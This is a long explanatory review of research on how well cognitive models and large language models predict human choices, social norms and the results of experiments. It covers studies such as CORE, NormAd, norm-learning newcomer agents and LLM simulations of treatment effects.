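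The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In these cases, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert, so they weren't using the experts' reliability only to break ties. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and the new formula was still short enough to read. This is a single example with fewer than 100 participants, but it shows how a model's predictions can help researchers find a better explanation of people's choices.

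### A much smaller model

Two of the researchers behind Centaur have since built a model from psychological principles. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, call Centaur a black box and present CORE as a more interpretable alternative. CORE has 452,608 parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion, and has never read anything except transcripts of experiments. It works roughly as follows:

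1. It converts the transcript into speech sounds and reads them one at a time.
2. At each step, it uses the current input to look up related items in its memory.
3. It compares the input with what the memory predicted and stores the difference.
4. Six layers of memory do this in turn, and the last one gives a probability for each button the person could press.

If we reduce a memory to a single number, the update is

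new memory = α × old memory + β × (what happened – α × old memory)

The number α is the fraction of the old memory that survives, and β is how strongly the model learns from surprise. Suppose a participant remembers a button paying 60 points, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The memory fades to 0.9 × 60 = 54 points, which is the model's prediction. If the button now pays 80, the surprise is 26 points. Half of that is added to the faded memory, so the new memory is 54 + 13 = 67 points.

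In CORE, the current input sets both α and β, so the model can forget faster or learn more in some contexts than in others. For example, at the boundary between two games, the timescale of one part of its memory fell by 80%, so that part forgot much faster. This makes sense because what the buttons paid in the last game is no longer relevant to the player.

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, using only experiments in which people responded by pressing buttons. They tested it on 597,873 choices from held-out sessions. The typical probability CORE gave to the choice a person made was 64%, compared with 58% for a standard network of matched size and 52% for Centaur. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies these experiments came from.

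Then they had CORE act as the participant in simulated experiments and checked whether its choices showed the effects the original studies reported. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects.

| Type of experiment | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
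| Language and social judgment | 7 of 12 |

A version of the model without forgetting reproduced only 42 effects. It mainly lost those that depend on the current trial or context, such as how the context changes people's willingness to take risks. So forgetting old information accounts for part of the model's success with context.

The effects CORE missed include some that make context hard to model. In a moral dilemma about sacrificing some people to save others, the wording changes what people choose, which is called a framing effect. Shoppers become more likely to favour quality over price when an inferior third option is added. People also take fewer risks in a context that makes them averse to losses than in one that encourages them to seek gains, but CORE did not.

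Binz and Schulz suggest that CORE does worst on language and social judgment because many of those tasks rely on knowledge that people acquire outside the laboratory. Someone who reads about a sacrifice already knows what death is and what others would think of causing it, but CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments, most of which are about something else. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by training the model on ordinary text first and checking whether the missing effects appear.

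Other misses have different causes. Some involve how people learn over the course of an experiment, such as the benefit of practising one rule at a time. Six of the 17 missed effects were in the right direction but not statistically significant. Some of those six are also unreliable in people. When Binz and Schulz drew new samples of the same size from the original participants, these effects reappeared only 65% to 85% of the time.

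### Known experiments and new ones

CORE's results come from an easier test than predicting choices in a new experiment. The held-out sessions and the simulated experiments came from the same studies as the training sessions, so the model had usually been trained on data from many other people who read the same instructions and faced the same options. The results show that a small set of principles can describe a wide range of known experiments, but they don't yet show that CORE can predict choices in new ones.

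The comparison with Centaur is also uneven. Binz and colleagues tuned Centaur only on the part of Psych-201 that was already in Psych-101, while CORE was trained on all 62 studies. Some of the 47 studies in which CORE did better may therefore have been in CORE's training data but not in Centaur's. A fair comparison would test both models on whole studies that neither was trained on.

The difference between the two tests can be large. Suppose a canteen runs ten experiments on how people choose lunch, and in each one about 80% of people take the dish nearest the till. That dish is soup in nine of the experiments and salad in the tenth. A model that has learned "people take soup" will predict new customers' choices well in those nine. If the tenth experiment is in the training data, the model can memorise salad as an exception and do well there too. The test will show that the model hasn't learned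 the rule about the till only if the modeller leaves the tenth experiment out of the training data, because the model will then predict soup there.

Some newer work keeps whole studies out of training so that models can be tested on them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains on 63 scenario-based studies from psychology and management and keeps its other studies separate. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) uses a broader dataset of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people in 210 experiments from fields such as psychology, political science and economics. These experiments had nationally representative samples of Americans, whereas Psych-101 leans heavily towards educated people in rich Western countries, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge.

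## Do language models know unwritten conventions, and can they pick up new ones?

CORE did worst on language and social judgment, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. Large language models might do well on these questions because they are trained on a great deal of text about everyday life. The best evidence that they do comes from the American survey that asked about reading in class, in church and on the sidewalk.

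### Predicting what Americans consider appropriate

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 participants rated 50 scenarios, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating of each scenario, and averaged its answers. These estimates explained 89% of the variance in the survey averages.

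They repeated the test in August 2025 with three newer models. The table shows how far each model's estimates were from the survey averages, and how many participants gave ratings that were further from those averages than the model's.

| Model | Average error (0–9 scale) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat using whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
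| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is fairer because participants could only answer in whole numbers. GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance, more than GPT-4.5, but had a larger average error. That can happen because the variance measure is unaffected by a constant offset. A model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would explain all of the variance but have an average error of one point.

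However, the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own. Someone who thinks cursing in a bar is completely fine, but knows that most people would give it a 6, answers 9 and is counted as three points off. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be. That is plausible, but probably not true of every rating.

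A follow-up by the same research group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. Six language models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each act were either right or wrong, even though they had been asked to estimate an average.

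People's errors differed, so averaging many people's estimates largely cancelled the errors out. The models tended to make the same errors as each other, so averaging several models helped little. The best estimates came from combining people and models. For example, if a group of people and a group of models each have a typical error of 0.6 points after averaging, and the two errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates has a typical error of 0.6 / √2, or about 0.42.

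Some of the shared errors are large. This is how the four models rated reading:

| Reading | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 3.03 | 2.15 |
| In church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 4.92 | 2.35 |
| On a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 7.64 | 6.67 | 7.52 | 3.25 |

People rated the sidewalk the least appropriate of the three places, but every model except GPT-5 rated it the most appropriate. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models' ratings, unlike people's, didn't take into account hymns and scripture in church. Mumbling usually sounds rude but is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, where people gave it 4 points and all four models gave it only between 1 and 2.

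These examples come from a list of GPT-4.5's ten worst errors, so they make the models look worse than they are. But different models' errors were also correlated across all 555 scenarios, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it might seem.

### Customs in other countries

Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated the differences and often misjudged which societies were stricter. For the typical scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

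The models were much better at telling situations apart within a society, and their ratings varied even more across scenarios than people's did. So they seem to capture how conventions differ between a library and a party, but not between libraries in different countries. When the prompt didn't name a society, the models' estimates closely resembled those for the United States.

The survey samples weren't nationally representative, but the large share of students probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because the correlations barely improved when GPT-5 was asked specifically about university students.

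Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NormAd*, tested cultural knowledge with about 2,600 short stories covering etiquette in 75 countries. GPT-4 wrote the stories from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational guide to customs around the world. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. A model has to say whether this was acceptable, unacceptable or neither, and it gets one of three hints:

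- the rule itself, in this case that a guest should leave a little food to show that there was plenty
- the country, Egypt, along with a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort
- the country alone.

Two graduate students who were given the rule judged 95.6% of 480 stories correctly. Students from India, China and South Korea who were given the country and the value got 91.6% right for their own countries, but they judged only 12 stories per country. Rao and colleagues didn't test people who were given only the country.

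Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, gave a corrected version of the test to newer models. The table compares two of them with GPT-4's original results.

| Hint | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 88% | 90% | 93% |
| Country and value | 62% | 63% | 72% |
| Country alone | 51% | 56% | 65% |

Singh and colleagues show that much of the newer models' apparent weakness on other countries' customs comes from how the test defines "neither". In 30.5% of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because the rule attached to the story doesn't apply to it. A model that is given only the name of a country isn't given that rule, so it can't work out that the rule is irrelevant.

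Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of the "neither" stories right. Its correct answers, 65.3% of all stories, came entirely from the other 69.5%, so it got 94% of those right. When Singh and colleagues asked only about those stories and allowed only yes or no, Gemini again got about 94% right, averaged over acceptable and unacceptable acts. GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran without step-by-step reasoning, got about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

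So Gemini has learned a great deal about national etiquette, which seems inconsistent with the weak correlations that Eriksson and colleagues found. They tested different models, but they also asked a different kind of question. *NormAd* covers customs included in guides for foreigners, and a model only has to judge whether an act respects them. The survey covers how strongly people feel about ordinary acts, such as how much Algerians mind someone reading a newspaper on a bus, and few writers record those feelings.

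The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Eriksson and colleagues found that models identified cultural differences best for kissing and flirting, and worst for acts such as talking and reading a newspaper. They suggest that people may write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. They treat this as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

### Conventions in videos and pictures

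In a story, the author has already picked out the details that matter. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses clips that people filmed from their own point of view. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The person filming could help at once but might get stuck too, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first and then help.

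For each of 1,853 questions about videos, the model chooses the best of five actions and the best of five reasons for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always picking the same option would score 25.3%. Without the video, Gemini's score fell to 22.1%, so it was using the video and not just the wording of the options.

When Rezaei and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes on 100 questions, they traced more than 70% to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. Some models recognised what was happening but prioritised the wrong norm. Showing models similar solved examples improved their scores, which suggests part of the gap came from missing knowledge.

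Those models are now well over a year old. A more recent test, *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), uses 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The pictures in each pair differ in one detail that matters culturally. For example, a guest in Japan presents a plate decorated with either three koi or four. Four is offensive at a celebration because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. A model receives each picture with the name of the country and classifies the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly.

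Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions raised these scores to 40.8% and 45.3%. So interpreting the pictures is part of the difficulty, but the models still got most pairs wrong when they could read what the pictures showed.

In 64% of the pairs, one picture shows a meaningful custom and the other a neutral act, so neither would upset anybody. A low score here therefore doesn't mean a model would offend people three times out of four. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart may miss the significance of a red envelope without giving bad advice about it. People may also find the distinction unclear. Yerukola and colleagues kept only 39% of their candidate pairs, after dropping those with poor pictures and those that local annotators disagreed on.

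### Learning a rule from being shut out

All of these tests concern conventions that existed before the models' training. Wynn and colleagues tested whether a model can pick up a new one, by inventing rules that are unlikely to appear in any training text. There were 48 of them, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The experiment works like this:

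1. Two language models, the established members of a group, discuss difficult exam questions. Both know the group's rule and follow it.
2. A third model, the newcomer, joins without knowing the rule. At first it mostly watches the others, and over 50 questions it takes part more and more.
3. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer the question.
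4. If the message breaks the rule, they reply only "No response." They never explain why.

In the simplest version, the newcomer could look back at its last ten discussions, but it rarely followed the rule. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, didn't solve the problem.

This version may have failed partly because the newcomer wasn't told there was a rule. It was instructed only to find constructive ways to get the others talking again if they were unwilling to engage. People who join a new office aren't told either, but most know from experience that groups have such rules, and look for one when everyone goes quiet.

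Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edits the newcomer's message before it is sent, and tried four designs for it. The simplest rewrites the message to resemble those in past discussions. Another writes down a guess at the rule, then applies it. A third compares messages that the group accepted with ones it rejected, and the last tracks what each member seems to believe and expect.

The simplest design did best, following the rule about 61% of the time. The results depended heavily on which model ran the component. Averaged over the designs, Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. The design that writes down the rule first varied especially widely, from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma.

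Compliance also varied with the kind of rule. The components followed the rule to include a check mark 79% of the time, but the rule to use the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. Language models can have trouble keeping an exact count while writing, so some of these failures may have little to do with understanding the group.

### Copying habits along with rules

Real groups also have members with personal quirks, so Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish". The better a component was at following the group's rule, the more of these habits it copied, whereas a newcomer who understood the group would have ignored them. In one case the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the component treated a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish" as required in every message.

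Copying everything is sensible when it has no drawbacks, because the rule will be among the things copied. Children also copy pointless actions, partly because they assume an adult wouldn't do them without a reason, but they do it less when copying has drawbacks. To see whether the models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for its answer.

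The components mostly kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, both the accuracy of the newcomer's answers and its rate of following the rule fell by more than half. The simplest design copied partly because its instructions ask for a message consistent with the patterns in past discussions, and a sonnet is such a pattern. The design that compares accepted and rejected messages has instructions to find the smallest rule that explains the difference, yet it still copied, though somewhat less.

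The choice of models limits how far these results generalise. The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the established members were GPT-5 Nano. The three models in the detailed comparison of components were far from the strongest available in 2026. Since Gemma 4 31B followed rules much better than the other two, a stronger model might do better still. However, Gemma 4 31B's large losses in the sonnet test suggest that a model can be good at following rules without being good at telling them from habits.

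### Who goes first?

The lightning-bolt rule is visible in every message, but many conventions are harder to spot because the same behaviour can have several causes. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that a group may cooperate because its members share expectations, because cooperation pays, or because they imitate each other. To tell these causes apart in groups of language models playing a public goods game, they privately asked each model what the others typically contributed and what they ought to contribute. The models agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was right. But asking raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10, so measuring a norm this way can disturb it.

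Drivers face the same ambiguity but can't ask each other what they mean. When two cars meet where only one can pass, one driver may slow down to let the other go, to look for a parking space, or because they are unsure what to do. The other driver has to judge the reason from a second or two of movement, and their own movement is a reply. If both wait, one may creep forward to show that they intend to go.

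Early self-driving cars were bad at following the unwritten conventions of yielding. In 2023 Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed videos people had posted of Waymo cars and of Teslas using Tesla's self-driving software. The cars sometimes failed to yield, or to go when others yielded to them. A car that stops out of caution can look as if it is offering to wait, so a mistake about one signal can cause the other driver to make a mistake too.

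By late 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, Waymo had made its cars more assertive because very passive driving causes problems in busy traffic. This probably helps when another driver is waiting for the car to move. But the cars may have become readier to go in every situation without getting better at recognising when someone has yielded to them. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the cars respond differently when a driver yields than when a driver slows for another reason in a similar encounter. They would need to do this in several cities, because a pause may mean "after you" in only some of them.

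### Knowing a convention and finding one out

A model can learn a widespread convention from text, without seeing anyone break it, because thousands of people have complained about it, joked about it or explained it to visitors. No such text exists for a convention found in only one office, so the model has to work out the rule from what people do and how they react.

A newcomer can also experiment, and it can change several things at once. Suppose it copies four things that established members do, and the group accepts its messages. If exactly one of the four is the rule, the newcomer can find it in two tries. It first leaves out two of them and sees whether the group shuts it out, which shows which pair contains the rule. Then it leaves out one of that pair to learn which of the two is the rule. The group may shut it out for up to two rounds, but afterward it can drop the three behaviors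 that aren't required. None of the components that Wynn and colleagues built plans tests like this, and they leave the question of when a newcomer should watch and when it should take part to future work.

It is easier if a colleague who knows the office's rule is willing to tell the model, and thinks to do so. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged about nine in ten of the *NormAd* stories correctly once they had the rule in words.

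## Can language models predict how people respond when a situation is changed?

A model that can classify an act as acceptable or unacceptable in one situation may still fail to predict how much people's behaviour changes when the situation does. Researchers call the difference in behaviour caused by changing one feature of a situation, and nothing else, a treatment effect. One example is the increase in cooperation when a prisoner's dilemma is called the Community Game instead of the Wall Street Game.

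Researchers can use a language model to estimate a treatment effect in two ways. They can describe the experiment and ask the model how large the effect will be. Or they can have the model simulate many participants, some in each version of the situation, and subtract one group's average response from the other's.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments, prompting it to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. The original experiments used nationally representative samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects in total. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

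A model's predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still get their sizes wrong. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is three times the real effect. According to *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025), GPT-4's raw predictions also systematically overestimated the effects, so its typical error was large compared with that of human forecasters.

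Other early results were weaker. As Gui and Toubia recount, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) simulated individual people in 11 behavioural economics experiments. The simulations predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects. *The AI interviewer* describes a larger attempt by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

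An interaction occurs when the effect of a change depends on context, as when a discount raises sales on weekdays but not at weekends. GPT-4 was much worse at predicting interactions. Part of the gap may come from the original studies, because detecting an interaction takes more participants than detecting a main effect of the same size, so published interactions tend to be less reliable.

Newer models do much better when researchers ask for the effect directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered for their studies, without the results. To keep models from relying on memory, as far as possible, Vivalt used only results that first became public after each model's training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers.

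Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, those errors are about 1 point and 2 points. But many of the true effects were also small, so comparing the model with simple guesses is a fairer test.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
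| No effect at all | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error was about 47% lower than that of a forecaster who always predicted zero. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise, because each study measured its effect on a limited sample. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was 62% lower than the zero forecast's.

GPT-4's tendency to exaggerate effects had also mostly disappeared. When Astra's forecast for one effect was 0.10 higher than for another, the actual effect was on average about 0.086 higher. The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to contain the actual effect 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did.

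The test favours well-described studies. Vivalt's procedure extracted 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 passed the matching and checks. Most of the others were dropped because the papers didn't report a result that clearly answered them. Forecasts were more accurate for longer plans, which fits the idea that models need the context in writing, though studies with long plans may differ in other ways.

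### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Many companies and researchers want simulated participants instead of a single forecast so they can ask follow-up questions or compare groups. They usually check a simulation by testing whether its answers resemble people's. Training on past experiments improves the resemblance. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* reports that its best model's predictions matched people's answers 36% better on studies it wasn't trained on.

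A simulation can give realistic answers and still get the effect of a change wrong. Suppose people's average support for a policy is 50 without a message and 55 with it. One simulation gives 60 and 65. Both averages are 10 points too high, but the 5-point effect is right because the errors cancel. Another simulation gives 52 and 52. Its averages are much closer to people's, but it shows no effect.

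In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested three small language models on data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate interventions or none. The models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about the same as two ordinary regressions trained on human answers. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

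Li and Ji then chose a prompt as a company might, by picking the one that produced the most realistic answers for people who had seen no intervention. The chosen prompt included answers from similar respondents. It made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8 points to 44.

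Effects on action were the hardest to estimate. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action among people, but 0.39 among one model's simulated participants, so the model overstated how closely action follows belief. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the estimated effects on beliefs generally fell, but the effects on action moved in no consistent direction. They also told the model that attitudes and actions are only loosely related, which improved its estimates for one intervention and made them much worse for another. All three models were cheap and already old in 2026, so the sizes of these errors may not apply to newer ones, though the point about errors cancelling applies to any model.

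### The right shift with the wrong sensitivities

Sun and colleagues found that a simulation can also shift choices in the right direction without weighing the options as people do. They had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products in about 140,000 trials, using cues about pleasure and practicality. One pair of cues described the purchase as either a treat or an ordinary one.

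On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a pleasure cue. The treat cue raised premium choices by 248% compared with the matching practical cue, and paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised them by 36%. To measure the models' sensitivity to price and quality, Sun and colleagues raised the premium product's price in small steps, up to double, and separately varied its quality.

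Both sensitivities changed as predicted in 26% of the combinations of model and cue. If each had moved up or down at random, this would have happened 25% of the time. Just one changed as predicted in 62% of combinations, and neither did in 12%. Counted separately, the sensitivities moved in the predicted direction 57% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The models' choices varied systematically with price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price made them 15 points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely. But a shopkeeper who relied on such a simulation might correctly learn that a tasting table sells more fancy jam and still misjudge how many customers a higher price would drive away from that table.

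The study had no human participants, so it compares the models with a theory and with earlier experiments on people. It also couldn't measure the sensitivities of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because the method needs probabilities that aren't available for these models.

### What a model fills in

Gui and Toubia identify a problem that could affect any simulation, however good the model. When a model simulates a shopper, it has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about the shopper and the shop, and it may fill it in differently for each price. In an experiment on people, by contrast, the participants and the shops already exist when the experimenter sets a price.

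Suppose a shopper has a 50% chance of buying a cola when it costs the same as its rival, and the chance falls by 10 percentage points for every dollar the cola costs above its rival. Both cost $5. If an experimenter raises the cola's price to $7 and leaves the rival's alone, the chance falls to 30%. But if a researcher's prompt to a language model states only that the cola costs $7, the model may simulate a shop where everything is expensive and the rival costs $6.50. The cola then costs only 50 cents more, so the chance of buying it is 45%, and the simulated effect is 5 points instead of 20.

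Gui and Toubia tested what a model assumes by asking GPT-4o-mini to fill in blanks about 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the rival product, and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible, since prices in real shops do move together and food near its expiry date is often cheap. But they mean that a researcher who changes only the stated price also changes the model's other assumptions.

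Gui and Toubia then recruited 1,000 people, excluded nine who failed attention checks, and asked the rest whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price. The share who said yes fell steadily as the price rose. In GPT-4o-mini's answers to a similar question, purchases first rose with price and then fell. This pattern remained even without the price of zero. The human answers are also hypothetical, so they may not match real sales, but demand that rises with price is implausible for groceries.

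The prompt leaves two questions open:

P(buy | someone sets the price to $7)

P(buy | the price happens to be $7)

The first question is about an experiment in which only the price changes. The second is about ordinary shops, where other things differ along with the price. The two questions have different answers, so a model that gives one answer to the prompt must get one of them wrong. A better model may guess more often which question the researcher means, but the prompt doesn't specify it.

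### Adding details, or explaining the experiment

Specifying more of the situation can help, but it can also distort the simulated choices. Giving each simulated shopper an age, income and other characteristics improved the demand curve somewhat but didn't remove the problem. When Gui and Toubia also stated a fixed price for Coca-Cola's rival, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, and mentioning it made it seem more important than it usually is.

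A researcher studying people can measure their income after they have chosen and adjust for it without affecting their choices. In a simulation, adding a fact to the prompt can change the choice. Gui and Toubia started with 14 facts about each person and gradually added others, such as personality and attitudes to risk, to reach 30. The model's error fell at first and then rose.

They had more success explaining the experiment in the prompt. They told the model that the price was random, what range it came from, and that the customer would see only one price and not know it was random. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the chance of buying fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still very large.

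Training on people's answers helped more. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. Its error was 13 points without the explanation and 11 with it. When they added irrelevant shopping records from Amazon to the training data, the error rose to 23 points without the explanation but only to 12 with it. The explanation seems to help a model keep what it learned from an experiment separate from what it learned from ordinary shopping.

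But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement in the untrained models may therefore come from the new role, and the comparison has the flaw that Gui and Toubia warn about.

A later study suggests that the explanation matters by itself. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the pricing task with GPT-4o. When they added a description of the experiment to the original prompt, the demand curve sloped downward. The model had previously treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and declined to buy, but with the description it treated the product as free.

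### Supplying the context first and the reasoning second

Kong and colleagues propose two stages. In the first, context formation, the researcher tells the model how the experiment works, including the versions that other participants see. In the second, context navigation, the researcher tells the model how to reason about that situation. The first stage alone was enough for prices. To see when the second stage matters, they simulated an experiment in which people learn from a queue.

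Each participant starts with $4 and can order a product that is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability. Waiting costs $1 per period, and each earlier buyer adds a period to the wait. In one version, nobody knows the product's value. In the other, about half the participants know it, so a queue suggests that someone who knew the value chose to buy.

For a participant who ignores that clue, the product is worth $1.75 on average. With no queue the wait is one period, and ordering leaves them with

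4 + 1.75 – 1 = $4.75

on average, which beats keeping the $4. With one person ahead the wait is two periods, and they would have only $3.75, so they shouldn't order. But if the queue convinces them that the product is good with a probability above 2 / 3.50, or 57%, ordering is worthwhile again. People's choices reflected the clue. When some participants knew the value, the others were less likely to buy with no queue, and a longer wait put them off less.

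With only the original instructions, GPT-4o didn't use the clue and compared $4.75 or $3.75 with $4 in both versions. Describing both versions made it more cautious when others knew the value, but it still never joined a queue. It reproduced both human patterns only after Kong and colleagues also instructed it to start from a belief about what it couldn't see, consider what the visible clue suggested, and update the belief.

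They found much the same in a crowdfunding game, where inventors can promise investors a bonus if an invention fails to attract enough money. A good invention is less likely to fail, so the promise costs its inventor less and can be a sign of quality. Among people, good inventions were funded more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when this was decided at random.

| Experiment | GPT-4o with instructions only | With the context | With the context and the reasoning |
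|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket prices | Inverted U | Downward slope | Downward slope |
| Queue | Neither pattern | One of two patterns | Both patterns |
| Crowdfunding | Reversed effect | Reversed effect | Correct direction |

The second stage is less useful for prediction than this table suggests. In the crowdfunding game, Kong and colleagues told the model to use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and then compare the expected payoffs. The people in the original experiment received no such instruction. Kong and colleagues took this reasoning from the original researchers' explanation of their results, and for a new experiment they suggest drawing it from pilot studies or the theory being tested. But simulated participants who are instructed to follow a theory can't provide much evidence for it.

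The reasoning also didn't produce accurate effect sizes. Informed buyers reduced the effect of waiting by 1.60 in the simulation, compared with 0.22 to 0.85 in three runs with people. More encouragingly, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the queue results from the context alone. If stronger models can work out the reasoning themselves, researchers may only need to supply the context, which they know before they run the experiment.

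### Stating an effect and producing it

In both of those games, people react to one another. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, studied such reactions more broadly with REFLEX, a test covering 30 experiments from classic studies of topics such as cooperation, voting and markets. They tested eight models in two ways. First they described each experiment to the model and asked which direction the effect would go. Then they had the model play all the participants, often over several rounds, and compared the results across versions of the experiment.

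The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so guessing would score about 0 and a perfect model would score 1. GLM-5.3 did best on both tests. It stated the right direction 92% of the time and the wrong one 7.3%, for a score of 0.847. In its simulations, the effect went the right way 66% of the time and the wrong way 20.7%, for a score of 0.453. All eight models were better at stating effects than at producing them in simulations.

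In an example from the paper, a model matches people's beliefs but still gets the effect of a change wrong. Suppose a change in the rules raises the probability that a person believes cooperation is beneficial from 1/4 to 3/4, and that simulated participants have the same beliefs as people. People cooperate only when they believe it is beneficial, so their cooperation rate also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The simulated participants always cooperate, perhaps because the model's developers trained it to be helpful, so the simulation shows no effect.

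| | Believe cooperation is beneficial | People who cooperate | Simulated participants who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| New rules | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Effect of the change | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If researchers asked the simulated participants only about their beliefs, the simulation would look perfect.

A model can match how often each person takes each action and still mispredict the effect of a change. In another of the paper's examples, two players each pick 0 or 1 at random and then pick again, and they succeed if their second picks match. The first player always repeats their first pick. If the second player can't see that pick, they repeat their own, and the pair succeeds half the time. If the second player can see it, a person copies it and the pair always succeeds, but the model picks the other number and the pair always fails. Showing the pick therefore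 raises the success rate by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by the same amount in the simulation, even though every player in both still picks each number half the time.

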